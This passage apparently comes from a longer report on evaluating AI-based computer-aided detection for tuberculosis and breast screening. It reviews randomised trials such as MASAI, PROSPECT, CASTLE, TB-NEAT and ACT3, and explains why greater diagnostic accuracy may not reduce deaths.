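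Eight years later, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) published a larger study, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. It compared about 496,000 mammograms that radiologists had read with CAD and 130,000 that they had read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and specificity was almost identical. Among radiologists who worked both ways, sensitivity was significantly lower with CAD. Neither study was randomised, so the clinics or patients may have differed in other ways, but it is hard to find any benefit in the results.

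The early studies had correctly shown that the software could mark cancers that radiologists had missed. But it also marked many healthy breasts, and radiologists had to decide which marks to act on. With about four cancers per 1,000 mammograms, nearly all the marks were false. Radiologists could easily dismiss a correct mark among so many false ones, or recall more healthy women to avoid missing a cancer.

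Modern software is more accurate, and the Swedish trial MASAI tested it in a different role. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. In the trial's AI group, software called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and the suspicious areas the software had marked, and they decided whom to recall.

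The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added two years of follow-up. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due.

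| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In the MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, radiologists supported by AI made 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, without recalling noticeably more healthy women. Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some grow too slowly to ever cause harm. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are a better sign of whether screening missed something important. The AI group had 12% fewer per woman, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference may be due to chance. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the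 whole interval is below that limit. AI support therefore saved a lot of work without making screening much worse on this measure, and may have improved it. MASAI has not shown that AI support reduces deaths from breast cancer.

Most of the saving came from dropping the second radiologist's reading of each mammogram, which is part of usual care in Sweden. A country where one radiologist reads each mammogram could not save as many readings this way, and a TB clinic with no radiologist has none to save.

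Most TB evaluations have measured the software's accuracy on its own or counted the cases a programme found. MASAI randomised women to usual care or the complete AI-supported arrangement, so its results reflect how radiologists reacted to the software. It counted the readings each arrangement needed and followed women who had been told their mammogram was normal to estimate how many cancers each arrangement had missed.

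A TB programme could similarly check whether people it cleared appear in the national TB register over the next year or two. This would be harder than in Sweden because many people with TB are never registered, and some of those who are registered will have caught the disease after their X-ray. In a randomised trial, both problems should affect the two groups about equally, so a clear excess of later cases in one group would suggest that its X-ray readings had missed more TB. EVALUATE has two suitable groups, but its registered aims do not include following up the people it cleared.

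## Randomised trials that followed patients

In Blantyre, 12 people started TB treatment after CAD screening, but some of them might have started it anyway. The most reliable way to measure what CAD added is to randomly assign patients to CAD or usual care, so that the groups differ only by chance and in the care they receive.

PROSPECT, the Blantyre trial, and CASTLE, a hospital trial also in Malawi, each randomised patients and followed them for 56 days. Few other studies of CAD have done this. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, evidence on outcomes such as survival and quality of life "remains limited". Its table of studies with patient or programme outcomes has seven entries. None is a completed trial of CAD against usual care, and the table omits PROSPECT and CASTLE.

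### PROSPECT: clinic patients with a cough

Between November 2018 and November 2019, MacPherson and colleagues assigned 1,462 adults to three groups:

- 473 people had usual care. They saw the clinic's own staff, who could order HIV and TB tests if they thought them necessary.
- 492 people had usual care plus an offer of an oral HIV test from the study team. The team walked anyone with HIV who was not on treatment to the HIV clinic.
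- 497 people had the same offer of HIV testing, plus CAD screening.

On day 56, the team checked health records and asked participants for sputum, regardless of any earlier tests. It could therefore look for TB that the clinic or the software had missed, which most CAD studies cannot do.

| | Usual care | HIV testing | HIV testing and CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started TB treatment | 5 (1.1%) | 8 (1.6%) | 15 (3.0%) |
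| Started it on the first day | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Median days to TB treatment | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Undiagnosed or untreated TB on day 56 | 2 of 382 | 4 of 414 | 2 of 410 |
| Undiagnosed or untreated HIV on day 56 | 10 of 377 | 2 of 414 | 1 of 415 |
| Deaths | 3 of 420 | 3 of 450 | 4 of 450 |
| Average quality-of-life score | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

At any given point in the 56 days, people in the CAD group were starting TB treatment at nearly three times the rate of people in usual care (hazard ratio 2.86, 95% confidence interval 1.04 to 7.87). The interval only just excludes 1, the value that would mean no difference between the groups.

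That comparison includes the effect of HIV testing, which might have prompted clinic staff to look for TB. Comparing the CAD group with the HIV-testing group removes this effect and gives a hazard ratio of 1.89 (0.80 to 4.46), so the difference could be due to chance.

The day-56 sputum tests are another reason for caution. They found two people with undiagnosed TB in each group, but there should have been more in the usual-care group if CAD had found cases that usual care missed. Adding the people who had started treatment gives seven known cases under usual care, 12 with HIV testing and 17 with CAD, although random assignment should have given all three groups about the same amount of TB. Perhaps more people with TB ended up in the CAD group by chance, which would explain part of the difference in treatment. Some cases may also have gone uncounted, because nearly a fifth of the people in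 the usual-care and CAD groups had no TB result on day 56. MacPherson and colleagues say the reason for the difference in known cases is unclear and may be chance.

Even if the increase in treatment was real, the software would not account for all of it. CAD sent 305 of the 497 people (61%) for a sputum test. MacPherson and colleagues note that the clinic would have tested a similar share of the usual-care group if staff had consistently followed national guidelines. If a nurse had offered Xpert to all 497 people, the clinic would probably have found at least as many cases, but would have needed 192 more tests. CAD saved those tests, but much of the gain in treatment probably came from the study team making sure that the other 305 were done.

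### Quality of life and cost in PROSPECT

Participants rated their health using the EQ-5D, a short questionnaire that covers pain, anxiety and getting around, among other things. A score of 1 means full health, and the worst states score below 0. After adjustment for starting scores, the CAD group scored 0.03 higher than usual care on day 56 (0.004 to 0.06). This is the only sign in PROSPECT that patients with access to CAD ended up healthier. But the HIV-testing group also scored 0.03 higher than usual care, and the difference between the CAD and HIV-testing groups was −0.002 (−0.03 to 0.02), so the improvement cannot be credited to CAD.

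HIV treatment cannot explain much of the average gain of 0.03 either. Across 450 people, that gain adds up to 13.5 points, but only nine more people started HIV treatment in the HIV-testing group than under usual care (15 compared with six). To account for the total, each of those nine would have had to gain 1.5 points, which is more than the whole distance from 0 to full health. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who received extra attention may have felt better or given more favourable answers. A negative HIV test may also have reassured some people.

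The researchers used these scores to calculate quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year with a score of 0.8 counts as 0.8 QALYs, so a gain of 0.03 that lasts 56 days is worth 0.03 × 56 ÷ 365, or about 0.005 QALYs. The researchers' own estimate, which adjusts for differences between the groups, was about 0.0043. HIV testing and CAD together cost an extra US$19.92 per person, or US$4,620 per QALY.

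Malawi has no official limit on what it will pay for a QALY. The researchers used limits of up to US$1,200, about three times the country's annual GDP per person. HIV testing alone cost US$901 per QALY and had an 84% chance of costing less than US$1,200. For HIV testing and CAD together, the chance was zero. Halving the price of an X-ray, from about US$11 to US$5, would only have reduced the cost of the combination to US$3,600 per QALY.

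For a clinic that already offers HIV testing, the relevant cost is that of adding CAD, about US$16 per person. The trial measured no further gain in quality of life from adding it.

Fifty-six days is a short time to judge the value of treating TB, though, because someone saved by treatment may live for decades. If the gain of 0.03 lasted a year, HIV testing and CAD would cost about US$660 per QALY, well below the limit. But HIV testing alone would then cost only about US$120 per QALY, so a longer follow-up would support adding CAD only if patients who had both eventually did better than those who had HIV testing alone.

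According to *MLW's Study Shows Robust Digital X-Ray Equipment Can Help in Diagnosing Pulmonary TB*, a page by the Malawian research programme behind the trial, the team shared its results with the group that drafted WHO's 2021 guideline. Several clinics in Blantyre had begun to use CAD. The programme then began a second trial, CASTLE.

### CASTLE: hospital patients with HIV

TB is the leading cause of death among people with HIV in African hospitals, and doctors often miss it. In *Enhanced Tuberculosis Diagnosis With Computer-aided Chest X-ray and Urine Lipoarabinomannan in Adults*, Burke, Nyirenda and colleagues tested whether a package of extra tests would help. Between September 2020 and February 2022, they recruited 415 adults with HIV at Zomba Central Hospital, whatever the reason they were admitted. About half could not walk unaided.

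The researchers randomly assigned each day to usual care or extra testing, so everyone admitted on the same day received the same care. On usual-care days, doctors could order any TB test the hospital offered. On extra-testing days, patients also had an X-ray read by CAD4TB version 6 and two urine tests, Determine-LAM and SILVAMP-LAM. The urine tests detect lipoarabinomannan (LAM), a substance in the wall of the TB bacterium, and are useful for patients who cannot cough up sputum or whose TB has spread beyond the lungs. If the CAD4TB score was 60 or more, the team also tried to collect sputum for Xpert.

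In the group with extra tests, 46 of 207 people (22.2%) started TB treatment in hospital, compared with 24 of 208 (11.5%) under usual care. The risk ratio was 1.92 (1.20 to 3.08), which is firmer evidence of an increase in treatment than PROSPECT provided. But 54 people (26.1%) in the group with extra tests died within 56 days, compared with 52 (25.0%) under usual care. The hazard ratio for death was 1.05 (0.72 to 1.53).

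Burke and colleagues attribute most of the extra treatment to Determine-LAM. National guidelines already recommended this test for every hospital patient with HIV, but only 38.5% of the usual-care group had it, compared with 97.1% of the group with extra tests. In that group, 29 people tested positive on the study team's Determine-LAM tests.

CAD probably added little. It flagged 102 of the 200 people with a score, and 67 of those had an Xpert test. The researchers report only seven positive Xpert results on sputum, far too few to account for the 22 extra people on treatment. Doctors could also see the X-rays and may have treated some patients because of them.

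Some of the extra patients may not have had TB. Of the 29 people with a positive Determine-LAM result, only three also tested positive on SILVAMP-LAM, and 22 had the faintest grade of positive result. Determine-LAM may still have been right, because other researchers later found that the main batch of SILVAMP-LAM used in the trial missed many cases. Only eight of the 226 people who gave a sputum sample had a positive culture, four in each group, but sputum cultures can miss TB outside the lungs. If many of the extra patients did not have TB, TB drugs could not have saved them and may have harmed some.

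### Separating CAD from the rest of a package

A hospital may reasonably want to know whether a package of tests works before it asks which part matters. Testing the package is also cheaper, since every additional trial group needs more participants. But the result applies only to the package. If deaths had fallen in CASTLE, the urine tests could have been responsible. The trial would therefore have been weak evidence for CAD, even though a supporter of the software could have truthfully said that AI-assisted diagnosis saved lives.

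PROSPECT could better separate the effect of CAD from that of HIV testing because it included a group that got HIV testing without CAD. To do the same, CASTLE would have needed a group that got the urine tests without CAD. Another option is a factorial design, in which researchers randomise each patient separately for CAD and for the urine tests. A quarter of the patients then get both, a quarter get neither, and the rest get one or the other. Researchers can use everyone in the trial to estimate the effect of each test, if neither test changes the effect of the other.

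Even that would not isolate the software's effect, because "CAD" in these trials means a software score, an X-ray that patients might not otherwise have had and often a sputum test. To measure what the software adds, a trial would need to compare it with another way of choosing whom to test, such as having a clinical officer read the same X-rays or testing sputum from everyone with a cough.

### Why neither trial could settle the question of deaths

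Neither trial found fewer deaths among patients with access to CAD, but neither was large enough to show that CAD makes no difference. MacPherson and colleagues planned PROSPECT to detect a difference in treatment. Based on an earlier study, they expected 17% of participants, or about 80 people in each group, to start treatment within 56 days, but only five, eight and 15 people in the three groups did. The researchers suspect that TB had become rarer in Blantyre because of HIV treatment, screening campaigns and preventive drugs.

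Only three people in PROSPECT's usual-care group died, so the trial could not have shown a statistically significant reduction in deaths even if nobody in the CAD group had died. If three deaths fell at random among the 870 people in these two groups whose survival the team could check, all three would be in the usual-care group about 11% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

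CASTLE had many more deaths, but its confidence interval for the hazard ratio, 0.72 to 1.53, still includes both a substantial benefit and a substantial harm. If 25 of every 100 patients die under usual care, those limits correspond to about 19 and 36 deaths. Burke and colleagues describe the trial as preliminary and too small to assess deaths. With about 207 people in each group, it had a good chance of detecting a benefit only if deaths fell from 25% to about 14%.

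The chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size, if the effect is real, is called its statistical power. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. If *a* is the share of people who die under usual care and *b* is the share who die with the new test, the approximate number needed is

participants per group = 7.85 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] ÷ (*a* − *b*)².

The 7.85 comes from choosing 80% power and a 5% significance level. The number needed depends mostly on the difference between *a* and *b*, and it roughly quadruples when that difference is halved.

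To detect a 20% fall in deaths, a trial in a clinic like the one in Blantyre would need about 98,000 people, roughly 100 times as many as PROSPECT had in its usual-care and CAD groups. A trial in a hospital like the one in Zomba would need about 2,200, five times as many as CASTLE had.

A fall of 20% is also optimistic, since the software can help only people who get treatment because of it. In PROSPECT, about two more people per 100 started treatment in the CAD group than under usual care. Suppose one in 20 of these extra patients would have died within 56 days without treatment, and that treatment halved the risk. Screening 100,000 people would then prevent about 50 of 714 deaths, a fall of 7%.

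In CASTLE, nearly 11 more people per 100 started treatment. To reduce deaths from 25% to 20%, the treatment would have had to save almost half of these additional patients. If it had saved one in five, deaths would have fallen to about 22.9%.

| Setting and assumed benefit | Deaths under usual care | Deaths with the new tests | Total participants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, deaths fall by 20% | 0.71% | 0.57% | 98,000 |
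| Clinic, treatment halves a 5% risk for the extra patients | 0.71% | 0.66% | 860,000 |
| Hospital, deaths fall by 20% | 25% | 20% | 2,200 |
| Hospital, treatment saves one in five of the extra patients | 25% | 22.9% | 12,500 |

These are rough estimates. The death rate in Blantyre is based on three deaths, and the 5% risk is only an illustration. The totals also don't account for dropout or for similarities among patients admitted on the same day, either of which would increase the number of participants needed.

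Longer follow-up would help detect a benefit if untreated patients tended to die after day 56, but it would also give clinicians more time to diagnose them through usual care, which would reduce the difference between the groups. Neither trial could measure whether earlier treatment prevented infections among people outside the trial, which may be one of the main benefits of finding TB early.

Because deaths are hard to study, researchers often use a surrogate, a measure that stands in for the outcome that matters. TB trials commonly use the number of patients who start treatment. This is a reasonable surrogate if the extra patients treated really have TB and would otherwise have gone untreated for a long time. PROSPECT and CASTLE both leave some doubt about whether this was true.

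Very large trials are possible where a health service already screens much of the population. In November 2026, England launched a trial to test whether AI in breast screening helps to find cancer earlier. The trial is due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Few countries with a lot of TB have the screening programmes and health records that would make a trial of this size easy to run.

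### Trials under way

A trial of CAD in primary care is recruiting 22,000 people in Yichang, the Chinese city where CAD had flagged many confirmed cases that radiologists' original reports had not. The protocol by Yang, Zhang and Jiang randomly assigns 22 townships to CAD or usual care. All participants have symptoms or signs that could be due to TB. In the CAD townships, a doctor reads each X-ray, sees the software's result and makes the final decision about further tests. In the others, doctors read the X-rays without the software.

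The main outcome is diagnostic yield, and the secondary outcomes are diagnostic delay and software accuracy. The protocol's abstract does not mention deaths or quality of life. Unlike the re-reading of old X-rays, the trial should therefore show whether CAD helps doctors find more cases, but not whether patients live longer. The team also records each doctor's opinion before and after seeing the CAD result, so it can count how often the software changes a decision. *Tundra Space's Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection Chest X-Ray Screening for Improving Tuberculosis Diagnostic Yield*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, gives December 2027 as the completion date.

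Even yield may be hard to compare. In the earlier Yichang study, 0.3% of patients had confirmed TB. At that rate, each group of 11,000 would include only about 33 people with the disease, though the trial's share may be higher because everyone in it has symptoms or signs. Patients from the same township are also likely to resemble one another, so randomising 22 townships provides less information than randomising 22,000 people individually.

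Faster X-ray reading does not guarantee a shorter diagnostic delay. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in the United Kingdom in which software moved suspicious X-rays up the reading queue. This prioritisation made no significant difference to the lung cancer pathway. In PROSPECT, the X-ray, the Xpert test and the treatment were all available at the same clinic, yet only six of the 15 people in the CAD group who started treatment did so on the first day.

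Another trial comes closer to measuring health. It covers 23 rural townships in Guangxi, in southern China, and Syfrah, a website that republishes registry entries, lists it as recruiting. In about half the townships, vans equipped with X-ray machines and CAD make one visit to screen people at high risk, such as those who are 65 or over, have diabetes or have had TB before. The other townships have usual care, in which patients go to a hospital when they feel ill. Two years later, the researchers survey both groups to see how common TB is.

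Finding people whom hospitals would soon have diagnosed anyway raises the vans' yield but has little effect on this outcome. The outcome can also reflect infections that the screening prevents. The researchers planned to detect a halving of cases, from 300 to 150 per 100,000 people at high risk, so they could easily miss a smaller benefit.

The final survey uses the same screening methods as the vans. If the software wrongly clears the X-ray of someone with TB but no symptoms, that person could go untreated in the first year and be missed again by the survey in the third. The survey could therefore underestimate how much TB remains and overestimate the fall in the screened townships.

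The Guangxi trial also tests a package of measures. The screened townships get home visits to encourage attendance, a van, X-rays, CAD and sputum tests, while the others get none of these. The trial could show that such a campaign reduces TB, but not whether the campaign would have worked as well with a radiologist reading the X-rays. EVALUATE, in Viet Nam, does compare CAD with a radiologist working alone, but it measures workload and yield.

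## Why a more accurate test can leave deaths unchanged

PROSPECT and CASTLE were too small to show whether CAD prevents deaths, but researchers have much more evidence about Xpert, the sputum test that usually follows a CAD flag. Before Xpert, most clinics in countries with a lot of TB used smear microscopy, which means looking for the bacteria under a microscope. It is cheap, but it misses many people who have few bacteria in their sputum, as is common in people with HIV. *The impact of the roll-out of rapid molecular diagnostic testing for tuberculosis* reports a sensitivity of 65% for microscopy and 88% for Xpert.

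WHO endorsed Xpert in December 2010, and expectations were high. *Xpert MTB/RIF* (Auld, Fielding and colleagues, 2016), a review of the trials that followed, cites a model in which the test prevented more than 100,000 deaths in five African countries over ten years.

### Xpert against the microscope

The first randomised trial was TB-NEAT, which Theron, Zijenah and colleagues (2013) describe in *Feasibility, accuracy, and clinical effect of point-of-care Xpert MTB/RIF testing*. They assigned 1,502 adults with TB symptoms at five clinics in southern and eastern Africa to Xpert or microscopy. At most of the clinics, a nurse with one day's training ran Xpert. Both groups could get results the same day, and patients had a chest X-ray while they waited. The team cultured sputum from everyone to identify the cases each test had missed.

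XTEND was larger and closer to ordinary practice. Churchyard, Stevens and colleagues built the trial into South Africa's national switch to Xpert and reported it in *Xpert MTB/RIF versus sputum microscopy as the initial diagnostic test for tuberculosis* (2015). They randomly chose ten of 20 laboratories to receive the machines immediately, while the other ten kept using microscopes and switched later. They followed 4,656 adults whose clinics had sent sputum to these laboratories.

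| | TB-NEAT, microscope | TB-NEAT, Xpert | XTEND, microscope | XTEND, Xpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 758 | 744 | 2,332 | 2,324 |
| Positive first test | 15% | 25% | 7.8% | 9.2% |
| Started TB treatment | 42% | 43% | 12.5% | 10.8% |
| Died within about six months | 63 (8%) | 58 (8%) | 116 (5.0%) | 91 (3.9%) |

In TB-NEAT, Xpert detected 83% of the people with a positive culture and microscopy detected 50%, with similar specificity. Yet almost the same number of people in the two groups started treatment, and almost the same number died.

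In XTEND, fewer patients died in the Xpert group, but patients in that group were healthier to begin with. They had fewer symptoms, and fewer of them were underweight. Staff at the Xpert clinics had just been trained, which may have led them to test a wider range of patients. After adjustment for these differences, the risk ratio for death was 1.10 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.62), so the trial is compatible with anything from a 25% lower risk of death with Xpert to a 62% higher one.

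TB-NEAT's main outcome was how ill patients still were after two and six months, and this did not differ between the groups either. But the researchers measured it only in people with a positive culture who had started treatment. This excluded people who went untreated because the test missed their TB, who had the most to gain from a more accurate test. The comparison could therefore show little more than whether starting treatment slightly earlier helped the patients who were treated.

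### What the pooled results show

Di Tanna, Khaki and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Xpert MTB/RIF on clinical outcomes in routine care settings*, combined individual patient records from five trials. Across the three trials with six-month death rates, the rate was 4.5% with Xpert and 5.3% with microscopy. The odds ratio was 0.88 (0.68 to 1.14). A 2021 Cochrane review, *Does using the Xpert MTB/RIF diagnostic test instead of smear microscopy*, reached almost the same estimate, a risk ratio of 0.89 (0.75 to 1.05), from a slightly different set of five trials.

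A later trial in Uganda combined Xpert with changes meant to speed up treatment. Katamba, Mochizuki and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a multicomponent strategy including decentralized molecular testing for tuberculosis*, randomly assigned ten health centres to receive on-site Xpert and help reorganising the clinic so that patients could start treatment the same day. Ten others continued with microscopy and sent some samples elsewhere for Xpert. In the centres with on-site Xpert, 56% more people were treated for confirmed TB within two weeks. The death rate there was 23% lower, but the confidence interval ran from 53% lower to 28% higher.

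*Variation in the observed effect of Xpert MTB/RIF testing for tuberculosis* reviewed eight studies and found fewer deaths with Xpert in all of them, by 6% to 40%, although only two of the differences were statistically significant. If Xpert made no difference, all eight studies would favour it by chance about once in 256 times. This slightly overstates the evidence, because one of the eight, XTEND, favours Xpert only before adjustment for how ill the patients were.

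Xpert therefore probably prevents some deaths, perhaps one in ten, though the evidence doesn't rule out zero. This is a small reduction for a test that found two thirds more TB cases in TB-NEAT.

It is unclear who benefits most from Xpert. Cochrane found that it probably reduces deaths among people with HIV (odds ratio 0.80, 0.67 to 0.96). In Uganda, Katamba and colleagues found that Xpert halved the death rate among people without HIV, but they found no reduction among people with it. Subgroup results often differ like this because each subgroup has few deaths.

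### Why the effect was so small

The best-supported explanation is that doctors were already treating many of the people whose TB the microscope missed. Doctors often start TB treatment based on symptoms or an X-ray, without a positive test, which is called empirical treatment.

TB-NEAT measured how much difference this made. At the end of the trial, the researchers ran Xpert on stored sputum from the microscopy group and found 98 people with a negative smear and a positive Xpert result. Doctors had already treated 67 of them (68%), nearly all on suspicion. (Auld and colleagues give the figure as 93%, but that is the share of the 67 whom doctors had treated on suspicion.)

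As a result, a gain of 33 percentage points in sensitivity raised the share of people treated by only seven points. Of the people with a positive culture, 92% started treatment in the Xpert group and 85% in the microscopy group. The Xpert group had 185 such people, so about 13 more were treated than would have been with microscopy. Even if treatment had saved a third of them, the trial would have recorded only four or five fewer deaths, out of about 60.

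Treatment on suspicion is not very precise. In TB-NEAT's microscopy group, about half of the people who started treatment had a negative culture, and Xpert reduced this share only slightly. XTEND had no cultures for comparison, but the share of treated patients with a positive test rose from 65% to 78% with Xpert. Xpert mostly gave doctors better evidence for treatment, and they treated about as many people as before.

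Doctors may also change their habits once they trust a test. Di Tanna and colleagues note that treatment on suspicion fell substantially over time in Cape Town, possibly because Xpert was available. If doctors stop treating people with negative results, the test's accuracy and the cases it misses matter more than they did in the early trials.

Late results are a weaker explanation. In XTEND, the laboratories were off-site, and the median time to treatment was seven days with Xpert and ten with microscopy. But TB-NEAT removed this delay. Among treated people with a positive culture, 66% of the Xpert group started treatment on the first day, compared with 44% of the microscopy group, yet the Xpert group was no healthier afterwards. *Impact of point-of-care Xpert MTB/RIF on tuberculosis treatment initiation* compared Xpert at the clinic with Xpert at a district hospital laboratory. According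 to Di Tanna and colleagues, testing at the clinic did not significantly increase the share of people treated. TB usually develops over weeks or months, so a few days matter little unless the patient is already very ill.

Losing patients between a positive result and treatment also explains only part of the problem. In XTEND, 16% of the people who tested positive had not started treatment within 28 days, and the share was similar in both groups. But in TB-NEAT, 182 of the 184 people with a positive Xpert result were treated, and deaths still barely differed between the groups.

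The trials were certainly too small. Churchyard and colleagues planned XTEND to detect a halving of deaths, because a pilot study had found 74% fewer deaths with Xpert. Auld and colleagues compare this with autopsy findings from hospital patients with HIV. TB had caused 37% of those deaths, and nearly half of the TB cases were undiagnosed at death. So even a perfect test, with treatment that always worked, would have prevented only about a fifth of deaths in that group. Outpatients may differ, but halving deaths was probably never possible.

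Di Tanna and colleagues calculate that a trial would need 16,064 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 8% to 7%. At the 5.3% death rate in their pooled data, detecting a fall of the same relative size would require about 25,000 people per group.

Finally, many patients had another serious illness. In XTEND, only a third of the people who knew they had HIV had ever taken HIV drugs. Those who had never taken them were over three times as likely to die as people without HIV. Finding their TB a little sooner would not have protected them from the other infections that kill people with untreated HIV.

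### A test that misses many cases but reduced deaths

The urine test used in CASTLE, Determine-LAM, is much less sensitive than Xpert. In a Cochrane review, Bjerrum and colleagues (2019) estimated that it detects about 42% of TB cases among people with HIV who have symptoms.

Even so, the urine test reduced deaths in a trial at ten African hospitals. In *Effect on mortality of point-of-care, urine-based lipoarabinomannan testing*, Peter, Zijenah and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned about 2,500 patients with HIV and TB symptoms to routine tests, with or without the urine test. Within eight weeks, 21% of those given the urine test died, compared with 25% of the others, a relative reduction of 17% (4% to 28%).

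The other large trial, STAMP, took place in Malawi and South Africa. Gupta-Wright, Corbett and colleagues (2018) tested the sputum of about 2,600 hospital patients with HIV, whether or not they had TB symptoms, and added urine tests for half of them. Within eight weeks, 18% of patients given the urine tests had died, compared with 21% of the others. That difference could be due to chance, but the reduction was clearer among patients with severe anaemia, a very weak immune system or suspected TB.

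The urine test was more useful than you would expect from its sensitivity, for two reasons. First, it found people whom other tests were likely to miss, because patients this ill often can't cough up sputum and their TB may have spread beyond the lungs. In the autopsies that Auld and colleagues cite, the disease had spread around the body in more than 85% of TB deaths. Second, these patients had little time. When a quarter of patients die within eight weeks, starting treatment a week earlier can save lives.

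Even when patients are severely ill, a better test does not always save lives. *Impact of Xpert MTB/RIF Testing on Tuberculosis Management and Outcomes* compared patients at a Ugandan hospital before and after it introduced Xpert. The hospital detected TB faster, but patients did not start treatment any sooner, and about as many died within two months. The researchers suggest that Xpert made little difference because the hospital was already getting microscopy results promptly and sensibly treating patients on suspicion of TB. In CASTLE, Burke and colleagues used the urine test and found no fall in deaths, but they had only about a sixth as many patients as either of the large trials and could easily have missed a 17% reduction.

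### The same test in a community with no screening

ACT3, a trial in the Vietnamese province of Ca Mau, instead used Xpert to screen whole communities. Marks, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Community-wide Screening for Tuberculosis in a High-Prevalence Setting*, randomly assigned 60 small areas to screening and 60 to usual care. Staff visited the screened areas once a year for three years. They asked everyone aged 15 or over, with or without symptoms, for sputum and tested it with Xpert.

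In the fourth year the researchers surveyed both sets of areas. They found TB in 126 of every 100,000 people in the screened areas and 226 of every 100,000 in the others, a reduction of 44% (22% to 60%).

Xpert was no more accurate in Ca Mau than in the African trials, but people in Ca Mau were less likely to be treated without it. In TB-NEAT, patients with a negative smear were already seeing a doctor, who had an X-ray and could treat them on suspicion. In Ca Mau, most of the people staff visited were at home and had no particular reason to see a doctor, so nobody was about to treat them on suspicion. Each round of screening also gave the programme another chance to find people it had missed, and each person treated early had less time to infect others.

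ACT3 measured how common TB was, not how many people died, and its survey used Xpert, as the screening did, so it would have missed some of the same people. The trial also found no reduction in TB infection among young children, which would have been direct evidence of less transmission. But the estimates, 3.3% infected in the screened areas and 2.6% in the others, were too imprecise to show whether transmission fell. ACT3 is still strong evidence, of a kind that case counts cannot provide, that a screening programme can change the health of a community.

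### A formula for the benefit

The different results make more sense if the benefit of a new test is written out as a calculation:

deaths prevented = (extra true cases found × share not otherwise treated in time × deaths prevented per case treated) − (extra false positives treated × deaths caused per false positive).

Once researchers know how common the disease is, they can use an accuracy study to estimate the number of extra true cases and false positives, but not the other terms.

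Suppose a new test raises sensitivity from 50% to 83%, as Xpert did in TB-NEAT, so that it detects 33 more of every 100 people with TB. The table compares a clinic where doctors often treat on suspicion with a hospital where they usually wait for a positive test. The clinic's 32% comes from TB-NEAT, and the other shares and risks are illustrative.

| | Clinic | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Extra true cases found | 33 | 33 |
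| Share not otherwise treated in time | 32% | 80% |
| Deaths prevented per case treated | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Deaths prevented | 0.53 | 6.60 |
| Extra false positives treated | 5 | 5 |
| Deaths caused, at 1 in 500 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Net deaths prevented | 0.52 | 6.59 |

The same gain in sensitivity prevents nearly 13 times as many deaths in the hospital as in the clinic. Even a less sensitive test that found only ten extra cases per 100 would prevent about two deaths in the hospital, more than the better test prevents in the clinic.

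False positives hardly matter in this example, but they can when TB is rare. If 1% of people have TB, there are 9,900 people without it for every 100 with it. If specificity falls by one percentage point, 99 more people would be treated by mistake. At the same assumed risk of 1 in 500, about 0.2 of them would die, cancelling over a third of the clinic's benefit. At the rate of 1 in 50 mentioned earlier, about two would have liver damage.

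The formula leaves out the benefits of shorter illness and fewer infections, so it understates the value of finding TB early. A programme could add these benefits, but estimating them would also require knowing who would have been treated anyway.

### When accuracy is enough

In *When Is Measuring Sensitivity and Specificity Sufficient To Evaluate a Diagnostic Test, and When Do We Need Randomized Trials?*, Lord, Irwig and Simes (2006) explain how a test's accuracy can be linked to existing trials of treatment, so that not every test needs a new trial.

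Their argument starts from a disease for which trials have shown that treatment works. Doctors used an older test to choose the patients for those trials. If a new test finds the same kind of patients, the trial results apply to them too, and researchers need only show that the new test is about as sensitive and has another advantage, such as fewer false positives or a lower price.

A more sensitive test is harder to judge because it finds extra patients, who would not have been in the treatment trials. They may have milder disease that would have caused no harm, or disease that responds differently to the drugs. Lord and colleagues conclude that a randomised trial is necessary unless there is good reason to think the extra cases are similar to those in the treatment trials or respond to treatment in the same way.

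The evidence on Xpert suggests that this test of similarity is not enough. The people found by Xpert but missed by microscopy did have TB, and there is little reason to doubt that the drugs worked for them. Deaths fell so little largely because many of these people were getting the drugs anyway. Linking accuracy to treatment trials therefore also requires evidence about usual care.

Another way to avoid a very large trial is to measure a surrogate, such as treatment starts, instead of deaths. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, set out what a surrogate must do to be a valid replacement. It has to predict the outcome that matters, and it has to capture the whole effect of the new test on that outcome. For deaths, the second condition is

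P(death | surrogate, test used) = P(death | surrogate).

Once we know whether a patient started treatment, knowing which test they had should not change our estimate of their chance of dying.

The Xpert trials do not appear to meet this condition. Among the 5,797 people in Di Tanna and colleagues' analysis who started treatment, 4.3% of those tested with Xpert died, compared with 6.7% of those tested with microscopy. The hazard ratio was 0.67 (0.50 to 0.90). One possible reason is that the two tests led doctors to treat different people. The Xpert group may have included more people at an early stage of TB, who were less likely to die whichever test they had. Di Tanna and colleagues warn that other differences between the groups could also be responsible.

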